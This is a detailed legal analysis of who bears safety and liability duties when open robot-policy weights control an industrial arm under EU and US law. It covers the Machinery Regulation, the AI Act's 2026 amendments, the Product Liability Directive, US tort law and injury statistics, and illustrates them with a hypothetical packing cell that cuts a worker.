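Six months after handover, the warehouse company replaces the cell's policy with a newer release. Under Article 18, anyone who carries out a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer of the machine, or of the affected part if it belongs to a larger assembly. The definition has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

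1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it reaches the market or enters service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

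A policy update that the integrator planned for isn't a substantial modification. But the integrator can't just write "updates permitted", because its risk assessment should cover the software changes it foresees. It would have to define which updates it means, perhaps by requiring the warehouse company to repeat a set of trials before using new weights.

The fourth condition matters most for an unplanned swap. Suppose the new policy creates a hazard by picking up box cutters, which the old one left alone. If controlling that hazard requires a light curtain wired into the safety controller, the warehouse company has made a substantial modification and must meet all the obligations in Article 10. If ordering boxes that arrive open would be enough, it has not made one. The same hazard can therefore have different legal results depending on the remedy it requires. A learned policy can easily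 create hazards that call for a different gripper, a cleared table or different training data, none of which obviously satisfies the condition.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no such condition. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, an unforeseen change would have been substantial if it might affect compliance with the essential requirements. Most unforeseen policy swaps would probably have met that test. The final wording spares operators a new assessment for every minor change, but it also lets a new policy change the cell's behaviour completely without anyone becoming the cell's new manufacturer.

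Dealers face a stricter rule than customers. Under Article 17, an importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a product so that compliance "might be affected". A dealer that loads an untested policy before delivery could therefore become the manufacturer, while a customer who loads the same file a week later might not. A separate EU directive on work equipment still requires employers to provide equipment that workers can use safely, but it doesn't require a new declaration of conformity or technical file for the modified cell.

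Official guidance may settle some of this. CECE, the European construction equipment association, reports in *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* that experts were still drafting guidance on substantial modification and safety components in April 2026. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, expected the Commission's full guide in the last quarter of that year.

### A developer that only publishes weights

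A developer that publishes weights and sells no hardware appears to have no duty under the Machinery Regulation unless it offers the weights as a safety component. Weights are a file of numbers with no linked or moving parts, so they are neither machinery nor partly completed machinery. They also don't match most of the related products the Regulation lists, such as chains and lifting accessories.

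Of these categories, interchangeable equipment is the closest. It means a device that an operator assembles with a machine already in service to change its function or give it a new one, and a downloaded policy does give an arm a new function. But the words "device" and "assembled" suggest hardware, and the legislators named software when they wanted to cover it, as in the definition of a safety component. This argument isn't conclusive, because the recitals also mention "digital devices", but that phrase alone is weak support for extending the category to every downloaded control program.

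The remaining category is safety components. The developer designed the packing policy to move objects, not to protect anyone, and its published weights don't become a safety component merely because a mistake could hurt someone. If the developer had instead published a network for detecting people and stopping robots, the weights could well be a safety component, even if they were free to download. A company that published such a network commercially would have the duties in Article 10, including a technical file, instructions and corrective action. A disclaimer would offer limited protection, since the definition depends on what the component was "designed or intended" to do.

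Refusal training, which teaches a policy not to carry out dangerous instructions, makes this distinction harder to draw. A developer that advertises it as protection for people nearby has arguably designed the weights to perform a safety function. The weights also meet the last part of the definition, because an ordinary policy without the feature could replace them. The developer could reply that the weights' main purpose is still packing. Either way, its lawyers have a reason to prefer a model card that promises nothing about safety. That is unfortunate because an integrator needs to know exactly what such training does and where it fails.

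For an ordinary policy, the developer doesn't have to supply assembly instructions, report known dangers to authorities or help the integrator complete its file. For ten years, the robot maker and the integrator must each be able to name the firms that supplied them with products covered by the Regulation. Weights are not such a product, so this rule doesn't require anyone to keep track of where the policy came from. The cell must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. These records might at least preserve the policy's version number.

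### Do frozen weights evolve?

Section 1.2.1 has extra rules for control systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed for varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the system must allow data about its safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for one year.

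Under Annex I, a notified body (an independent testing organisation approved by a national authority) must take part in the assessment when a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that this is obligatory for this part of the list.

The integrator finishes training the packing cell's weights before installing them, and they don't change by themselves, so on a narrow reading the system isn't self-evolving. That reading fits the ordinary meaning of the term and Annex III, which mentions a machine's "learning phase" and hazards from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The European Union also exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving" from the rules on outside assessment.

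But the same recital describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed a VLA in that sense. The recitals justify stricter treatment of non-exempt systems by citing their data dependence, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. At least the first three apply equally to a frozen network and one that keeps learning. On this broader reading, the stricter treatment depends on how the software was trained, whether or not training continues after sale.

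The narrow reading fits the text better, though it leaves out many of the systems that apparently worried the legislators. In an undated note, IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives consider the meaning unresolved. The *Joint industry position* on these provisions objects that uncertainty about assessment procedures affects how firms design their software. The testing organisations' recommendation sheet on the two Annex I categories appears in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

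Some systems fall between the two readings. A cell that uploads its recordings and retrains itself every night surely evolves, even if its weights stay fixed during each shift. A policy that learns a task from demonstrations in its input is harder to classify because its behaviour changes while its weights don't.

Whether frozen weights count as self-evolving doesn't affect whether the packing cell needs an outside assessor, because the policy performs no safety function. It does affect whether the integrator must keep the arm from acting outside its defined task, a rule that picking up a cutter nobody wanted packed arguably breaks. Even if frozen weights don't count, the integrator still has to deal with errors in the control logic. The question matters more for a robot like Agility's Digit 5, which relies on AI to detect people. If frozen weights count as self-evolving, a notified body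 must assess that function; otherwise, the manufacturer might be able to assess it alone.

### Machinery leaves the AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside conformity assessment under its sector's law. Until July 2026, the Act listed machinery in Section A of Annex I, which would have made the high-risk rules apply directly.

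The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to Section B. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), little of the AI Act applies to Section B products beyond the classification rule, a new provision on testing in real conditions and some closing articles.

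The Commission must now add the missing requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

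None of this changes much for the packing cell. Machines outside the Machinery Regulation's Annex I are not high-risk under the AI Act, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from the UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The department, which examined the change because the machinery rules apply in Northern Ireland, expects relatively few machines to meet the threshold at present.

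The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define "safety component" differently. The AI Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety, even if the component has another purpose. A packing policy might therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. It would still not be high-risk, because the cell needs no outside assessment.

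### The duty to inform system makers

Article 25 of the AI Act addresses the integrator's problem with its technical file. A firm that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. When a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate too. The July 2026 amendments spelled out that the original provider must share documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give access for testing and validation, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

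Under the same amendments, these duties don't apply to machinery. Article 25 isn't among the provisions that still apply to Section B products, or among those that the Commission's delegated acts must reflect. The Commission might try to add a similar duty to Annex III, but that annex sets requirements for the design of machines, so a duty on an outside model supplier would fit poorly there.

Most open developers would have been exempt from the duty to make a written agreement anyway, because it doesn't apply to those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they publish a general-purpose AI model. The exemption covers licences like the Apache licence that Runway chose for Praxis-1, but it might not cover a custom licence that restricts commercial use.

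The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models remain in force, but here too, providers of many open models don't have to supply documentation to firms that build on those models. It is also unclear whether any robot policy counts as a general-purpose model. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission considers how much compute was used in training and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A VLA that outputs only actions doesn't fit these criteria easily, though a world-action model that also predicts video comes closer.

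Because of the July 2026 change, a firm that buys a closed model for a safety function loses the right it would have had to the supplier's cooperation. The change makes little difference to an integrator that downloads an open policy for an ordinary packing cell.

### Lower costs or weaker protection?

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital industries, campaigned for the change alongside more than 50 other associations. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) argues that manufacturers would otherwise have had to assess the same product under two laws, and estimates that a typical small or medium-sized firm will save up to €600,000 in the first year. The figure draws on a report by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, so it comes from parties with an interest in lighter rules. Only makers of high-risk machines would have faced the double assessment. If the British department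 is right that few machines qualify, few firms will save close to that amount.

The complaint about duplication is still partly justified. A maker of an AI-based anti-collision device would have had to satisfy two sets of rules for the same component, and a single technical file is also easier for an inspector to follow.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), writing in Social Europe, objects that the change leaves workers without equivalent AI-specific protection until 2028. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, and the driver and safety representative have no record they could use to find out why. The ETUC accepts that manufacturers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but points out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

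The July regulation also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. If the Commission's delegated act arrives on time, workers will get the new requirements no later than they would have under the postponed rules. A late or weakened act would be a real loss. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, likewise concludes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

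The Machinery Regulation's narrow recording rule strengthens the ETUC's point about records. The rule requires recording for self-evolving safety software, but only so that manufacturers can demonstrate conformity to an authority that gives reasons for its request. It doesn't give the driver or the safety representative access to the records. If frozen weights don't count as self-evolving, the rule may not require a recording at all.

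### Employers' duties in the United States

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates the employer that uses the packing cell, and no federal rule requires an integrator to sign a declaration of conformity before selling a robot cell. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so its inspectors rely on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance. They also rely on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

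To prove a breach of that clause, OSHA must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. An inspector can use the voluntary standard ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, as evidence that the industry knew of a hazard and had a practical remedy, but ignoring the standard does not by itself break federal law. The standard divides tasks between robot makers and integrators much as ISO does. Customers often write it into purchase contracts, which can give an integrator a duty that federal safety law does not.

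Under this system, the warehouse company has a continuing duty to its workers, and it makes little difference whether it bought the cell, built it or changed the control policy. Swapping the control policy therefore doesn't open the gap left by the EU's definition of substantial modification. An integrator can also fall under OSHA's authority, because its own staff may work in the cell and because OSHA's policy for sites with several employers allows inspectors to cite an employer that created a hazard for another employer's workers. A developer that only publishes weights has no comparable role at the site.

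The weakness is that nobody has to produce a technical file in advance, so OSHA may first hear of a robot cell after an injury. New kinds of policy behaviour also make it harder to show that a hazard was recognised. Everyone knows that moving arms can crush people, but an employer might plausibly deny knowing that a policy update could make the arm reach for cutters. That denial would be much less plausible if the developer had published the finding.

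### Robots in the home

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers machines for consumers as well as for factories, but excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi therefore falls under the radio equipment rules, which include requirements for users' health and safety. A humanoid that its maker sells for washing dishes might be a household appliance too. One that helps someone out of bed is less clearly a household appliance, and might fall under the Machinery Regulation or, depending on its purpose, the law on medical devices. The EU's general product safety rules apply to consumer products that no more specific law covers.

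Radio equipment remains in Section A of the AI Act's list, so the high-risk rules could still apply directly to an AI safety component in a home robot. They would apply only if the robot needed an outside assessment for health or safety reasons, and an assessment that concerns only radio spectrum doesn't count.

If the Machinery Regulation applies to a home robot, the robot's maker must provide essential safety information on paper for non-professional users. The owner has few duties. Under Article 18, a non-professional user who substantially modifies a machine for their own use does not become its manufacturer. An owner can therefore download an open policy that changes how the robot moves around their children without having to do a risk assessment.

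In the United States, OSHA's rules protect employees, so they don't cover a family using a robot at home. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has authority over most consumer products, but it doesn't approve robots before sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury must report it to the commission. It is doubtful that this duty would apply to a developer that gave away only the model's weights, since the weights might not be a consumer product.

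## When an open model counts as a defective product

A developer that has no duties under the Machinery Regulation may still have to compensate an injured worker under product liability law. Public authorities enforce the machinery rules, which apply before a machine enters service, whereas product liability law lets an injured person sue the product's maker after an accident. Liability law doesn't require anyone to run a test, but the risk of paying damages gives firms a reason to prevent injuries.

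### Liability without fault

In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to show that somebody was careless. Under strict product liability, they only have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The manufacturer then has to pay even if it was careful.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people in general are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A robot arm that simply can't pick anything up isn't defective in this sense. Courts have to consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and what other products they would probably use with it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine user's lapse of concentration, so it would probably cover someone leaving a box cutter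 among the goods.

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property and data, with exceptions for professional use. If the packing arm breaks the warehouse company's glassware, the company has to rely on its contracts or other national law.

### When the new rules apply

The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which the European Union corrected in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law, and many will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, lists three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public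 progress, including Spain and Greece.

Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Bundestag passed its law on 8 October, and that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. A directive binds private parties only through national law, so in a state that is late in passing its law, an injured person would have to rely on the old national rules. The courts must interpret those rules in line with the new Directive as far as their wording allows.

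The start date also matters for models that are already online. Runway published the weights of Praxis-1 in November 2026, so it could argue that the old rules govern them. Under those rules, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. An integrator that builds the same weights into a cell in 2027 comes under the new rules. The Directive does not settle whether downloading a 2026 file in 2027 counts as a new supply.

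### Are weights a product?

The Directive names software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, which ends the old dispute over whether it is one. A firm that develops software is its manufacturer. However, "information" is not a product, and the European Union's examples of information are media files, e-books and bare source code.

A court would probably treat a policy's weights as software rather than as content like an e-book, at least when they come with the code that runs them. Software counts as a product because it can cause damage when it runs. A policy's weights largely determine what a robot does, whereas an e-book affects the world only through a reader. A developer could still argue that weights are like an e-book, since they are a file of numbers that does nothing until other software runs it. The AI Act's recitals give this argument some support because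 they treat models as components of AI systems, not as systems in their own right.

The developer might be liable even if the court decided that the model was not itself a product. A component is any item, tangible or not, that someone integrates into a product or connects to it. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the manufacturers of both are liable, provided that the product's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's original bill, explains that this liability can apply to the maker of a component that is not itself a product. Its main example is a digital service that a machine needs in order to function.

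The integrator of the packing cell is therefore liable for defects in the policy as well as for its own work. It can't defend itself by showing that the dangerous behaviour came from somebody else's weights.

### The open-source exclusion

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If an integrator builds a robot control model of this kind into a product it sells, an injured person can sue the integrator but not the model's developer.

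The exclusion covers only software that is free and open-source and is supplied non-commercially. Free and open-source means that the source code is open and anyone may run, study, change and redistribute the software. A company that publishes weights under a standard open-source licence may meet this condition but not the non-commercial one, because supply in the course of a business counts as commercial even when it is free of charge.

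Weights don't fit the first part neatly either. The European Union wrote it with ordinary programs in mind, where an engineer can read the source code to see why the program does something. Anyone can change published weights by fine-tuning them, but nobody can read them to see why the model does something, and many developers keep the training data private. A claimant could argue that such a release isn't really open. A developer could answer that everyone, including the developer, modifies the model by changing its weights.

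### Four hard cases of commercial activity

The Directive does not define "commercial activity". According to its recitals, charging a price is commercial, and so is supplying software in exchange for personal data, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Posting software on an open repository is not commercial in itself. The German government mostly repeats these points in the reasons for its bill, so the answers below are predictions.

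The easiest case is a university laboratory that publishes weights alongside a paper, under an open licence. The exclusion should apply, because supply by non-profit organisations is in principle not commercial. This is less certain if a company sponsored the work in return for early access, or if the university also sells licences to firms that want different terms. The recitals treat products made for a publicly funded service as having an economic character, but publishing research for anyone to use is hardly such a service.

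A chip maker that gives weights away is a much closer case. It charges no price and may collect no personal data, so neither of the recitals' examples of commercial supply applies. But the weights run best on its own chips, and every integrator that adopts them is a likely customer. The recitals also list goods given away in a sponsoring campaign as an example of free supply with a business character. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, supports treating such a release as commercial. Its recitals treat supply as commercial when the manufacturer intends to make money, for instance by offering a software platform through which it sells other services. A court could well look to that Act even though it is a different law, and the chip maker would probably lose.

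The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals address a start-up that gives weights away and sells support more directly, because they treat charging for support as commercial if the fee does more than recover costs. The start-up could argue that an integrator who never bought support received the weights outside any business relationship. This argument seems weak, since the start-up finds its customers by giving the weights away.

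A non-commercial licence forbids business use, which removes one of the freedoms that define free and open-source software, so the exclusion no longer applies. A university that chose such a licence would still have a defence, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market, and placing a product on the market requires a commercial activity. A company that used one to advertise a paid version would be more exposed to liability. Its best argument might be that an integrator who broke the licence wasn't using the weights in a foreseeable way. The recitals tie foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and ignoring licence terms isn't lawful, even though firms often do it.

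The exclusion applies only to strict liability. A university could still face a negligence claim under national law if it saw its robot arm swing a knife at someone during tests and published the weights without mentioning it.

### What a commercial developer can say in its defence

If the packing policy came from a company and the exclusion does not apply, an injured packer would have to show that the weights were defective and that they made the cell defective. A court could reasonably expect more safety from a model marketed as "factory-floor ready", as NVIDIA describes GR00T N1.7, than from one that its developer presented as an experiment.

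A warning in the model card against use near people would give the developer only limited protection. Such a warning affects what the public can expect, but under the Directive it cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If most adopters foreseeably use the model near people anyway, a court may give the warning little weight.

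Fine-tuning offers a better defence. A manufacturer isn't liable if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The integrator fine-tuned the packing policy, so the defect may have been introduced then. The developer could run the arm on the original weights, with a box cutter in front of it, to show that it doesn't reach for the cutter. But if it does, the test would support the packer's case by showing that the defect existed before fine-tuning.

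This defence is not available for defective software that is still within the manufacturer's control, and control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer can always post corrected weights, so a claimant could argue that the developer keeps control as long as its page is online. The developer would answer that it cannot install anything on the integrator's computer and doesn't know the computer exists. The European Union accepts a similar excuse when an owner fails to install a security update. It is much less clear how the rule applies when the developer could have corrected dangerous behaviour in the model but did not.

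A component maker is also not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the whole product. The developer would point out that the integrator chose a gripper that can hold a blade and put the arm beside two workers.

Finally, a manufacturer can argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. It is not enough that the manufacturer itself was unaware of the defect. Research groups have published tests in which policies hand over knives and push forks into sockets, so a developer would struggle to argue that such behaviour was undiscoverable. States may withhold this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so.

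### Getting at the evidence

A packer whose hand is cut by a robot arm is unlikely to know about the model's normalisation files. The Directive therefore lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. The defendant may have to compile material that did not exist as a document, and the court can require it in a form that is easy to understand. For example, an integrator might have to turn its logs into an account of what the arm did in the ten seconds before the injury.

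Courts must also presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
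| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The last presumption seems designed for cases like this one. The recitals list machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording for the difficulty requirement, and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

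Under this law, a breach of a safety requirement in the Machinery Regulation can lead a court to presume that a product is defective. If the integrator's technical file contains no assessment of loose blades, the packer can use that omission to invoke the presumption. An integrator that assessed them and kept the trial records has evidence to rebut it.

The disclosure rules apply only between the parties to a case. If the packer sues only the integrator, national law decides whether the developer must produce its test results. This gives a claimant a reason to sue the developer as well, even when the integrator could pay the whole sum. It also means an integrator who relied on an excluded university release may have to defend the policy without the university's records.

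### Design, warnings and components in American law

State courts and legislatures make most American product liability law, so the details vary by state. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a nonbinding summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998.

Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This comes close to asking whether the designer was careless, although some states ask instead what an ordinary consumer would expect. The packing cell has an obvious alternative design, a suction gripper too wide to seal on a cutter. For the policy, a claimant might point to the refusal training that Chen and colleagues tested, though it dealt with dangerous instructions rather than stray objects.

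A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. A frank model card helps a developer more here than in Europe, because a warning that reaches the integrator may be all the developer owed.

Section 5 of the Restatement limits the liability of component suppliers. A supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise, it is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. The usual reason for this limit is that the maker of a general-purpose valve cannot be expected to study every machine that might contain one.

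Like the valve's maker, the developer of an open policy can't foresee every cell in which it will be used. Unlike a valve, though, the policy selects its own targets, and a tendency to grasp exposed blades could be a defect wherever it runs. If the court accepts the comparison with the valve, a developer that only publishes weights faces little risk of liability. One that helps an integrator adapt them, as Physical Intelligence does with some partners, comes closer to substantial participation, though general technical advice is usually not enough. The rule therefore discourages developers from working closely with integrators, even though doing so would probably make the cells safer.

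The sophisticated-user defence also limits the duty to warn. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer need not warn trained users about dangers that they already know or should know. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), which concerned a related defence for skilled intermediaries, the same court let a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass on warnings, but only if that reliance was reasonable. A professional integrator should know that robots can hold sharp things, but it may not know that a particular policy tends to pick up bright objects with handles. A developer that doesn't know who has downloaded its weights would also find it hard to show that it reasonably relied on those people to pass on warnings.

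### Is software a product in the United States?

Under the Restatement, products are mainly tangible goods, but other things count if people distribute and use them in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who ate poisonous mushrooms sued the publisher of a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants' risk was not a product, partly because nobody distributed it commercially. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

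The packing cell, including its software, is plainly a product, so this dispute doesn't protect the integrator. It matters for the developer, which supplied only the file. No American court seems to have ruled yet on whether a developer is liable when its openly published weights cause an injury through another firm's machine.

Giving a model away isn't a complete defense in the United States either. The Restatement covers firms that give products away to promote some other commercial activity, a description that fits the chip maker much better than the university. An injured person can also try to prove negligence, whether or not weights count as a product.

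The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Leake & Andersson, explains that a developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it had taken "all possible care", except for harm that results from a substantial modification. Firms that use a system and substantially modify it would also count as developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

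Disputes under this bill would therefore also center mainly on fine-tuning. Training on an integrator's 300 demonstrations might relieve the original developer of liability and expose whoever ran the training to it. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. As of 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

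### What an "as is" clause can do

Open licences commonly provide the weights "as is" and exclude liability for damage. The "as is" wording removes promises that the law would otherwise read into a supply contract, such as a promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use. If the policy packs badly and the integrator loses its customer, the integrator probably can't recover the loss from the developer.

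The clause does not bind the packer, who never agreed to it, because a contract can waive only the rights of its parties. The Directive forbids any contract term that limits liability towards an injured person. Under the Restatement, disclaimers have no effect on claims for injuries from new products.

The "as is" clause alone probably does not stop an integrator that has compensated the packer from recovering part of the money from the developer, because it concerns the quality of the weights, not compensation for third parties. A broader clause that excludes all liability to the user might prevent recovery. The outcome depends on national or state law. German courts, for example, can strike down unfair standard terms even between businesses.

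Under the Directive, an integrator cannot recover from a small software manufacturer if the integrator waived that right by contract. "Small" means fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, including linked companies, so the rule could protect a start-up but not a large chip maker. It is doubtful whether downloading a file under a public licence amounts to such a waiver. A signed contract would be safer for the start-up, but signatures are difficult to get when anyone can download the weights.

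The AI LEAD Act would go further than the Directive. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would make contract terms between a developer and the firm using its system unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably limited liability under the Act.

### One cut hand, two legal systems

A year after handover, the packing arm picks up a cutter lying half under a bag and carries it towards the box just as a packer reaches in. The blade cuts a tendon in the packer's hand. The arm stayed within its speed and force limits, and the scanner worked.

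| Firm | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Liable as manufacturer of the cell and its policy | Liable if a safer design was reasonable or a warning was missing |
| Robot maker | Probably not liable, since the arm carried out its commands | Probably not liable, under the component rule |
| Commercial developer | Liable if the published weights were already defective | Uncertain; depends on the product, component and warning rules |
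| University developer | Excluded, unless negligent under national law | Probably liable only for negligence |
| Warehouse company | Depends on national rules for employers | Workers' compensation, but usually no lawsuit |

In the EU, the packer can sue the integrator and a commercial developer together, and each is liable for the full amount. The court may reduce the compensation if the packer left the cutter there, but not if a colleague left it there by mistake.

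Suppose the award is €200,000 and the packer collects it all from the integrator. The integrator can then seek a contribution from the developer if the developer is also liable. The German government's bill divides the cost mainly according to how much each party contributed to the damage. If a court put 70% on the integrator, for ignoring cutters in its risk assessment, and 30% on the developer, the integrator would recover €60,000. It would recover nothing under these rules from an excluded university, a small start-up that had obtained a valid waiver, or a company with no money left. It might also have to search abroad for the developer's assets.

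The packer may also receive accident insurance payments. In Germany, the statutory scheme pays, and the packer normally cannot claim against the employer unless the employer acted intentionally. The insurer can then try to recover its costs from the manufacturer. The warehouse company's position is less clear if it built the cell itself, because the Directive treats it as a manufacturer but has no rule on how that liability interacts with national protection for employers.

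In the United States, workers' compensation pays the packer's medical costs and part of the lost wages, regardless of fault. In exchange, the packer normally can't sue the warehouse company. Workers' compensation pays nothing for pain, so the packer has a strong reason to sue the suppliers. If the insurer has paid $50,000 and the packer then wins $300,000 from the integrator, the insurer can usually recover much of its $50,000 from the award.

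The integrator may want the warehouse company, whose staff left the cutter there, to share the cost. Most states don't allow this unless the company agreed by contract to cover such claims. New York also allows it for certain grave injuries, such as the loss of a hand, but a repaired tendon would not qualify. In some states the jury can still assign part of the fault to the warehouse company, and the packer then loses that share of the damages. Integrators therefore often try to negotiate an indemnity before installation, and a warehouse company that signs one gives up much of its immunity.

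The claim is weakest if the warehouse company replaced the policy with a free university release before the accident, without the integrator's agreement. If having the boxes arrive open would have removed the danger, the company did not become the manufacturer, because the Directive relies here on the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification. The Directive excludes the university. The integrator can argue that the cell was safe when supplied, so the packer would have to show that a gripper able to hold a blade was a defect from the start. If that fails, nobody owes the packer compensation under the Directive, even though the machine cut the packer's hand while operating exactly as its software directed.

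## What robot injury records show about causes and responsible parties

The packer with the cut tendon is a hypothetical example. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly traced a real injury to an open robot policy. Injuries from older robots are better documented. Many of the serious ones happened when somebody went near the robot to repair it or clear a fault, and investigators mostly attributed them to the employer or the injured worker. Those findings may not apply to a cell where people work all day beside a robot running a learned policy. If such a robot injured someone, the usual records probably wouldn't identify the policy.

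### The main datasets

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the fullest count of American deaths, finding 41 in 26 years. Layne, who worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, used the national census of fatal work injuries. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match. Layne believes this method missed some deaths. CDC's overview, *Robotics in the Workplace*, still cites the study.

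OSHA's incident reports alone give a lower count. In *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an article for a robotics trade association, Anandan (2015) reports that they list 37 accidents and 27 deaths from 1984 to 2013. That is 0.9 deaths a year, compared with 1.6 in Layne's study. The periods differ, and the census Layne used also draws on death certificates, medical examiners and news reports, so it probably includes cases that OSHA never investigated.

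Even a death can go unnoticed for years. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) described a recent case as the first documented robot-related death in the United States, but Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm struck a worker at a car plant and kept running for half an hour before anyone found the body.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in the serious injury reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Employers must file such a report within 24 hours if a worker loses an eye, suffers an amputation or is admitted to hospital.

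The largest set of records, from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), also includes minor injuries. Three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible claims and found that 1,076 involved robots. About 85% of those led to medical treatment only or to no more than seven days off work. Nearly a third of the 1,076 were strains or falls, for example from lifting parts into a machine, so a claim can involve a robot that never moved.

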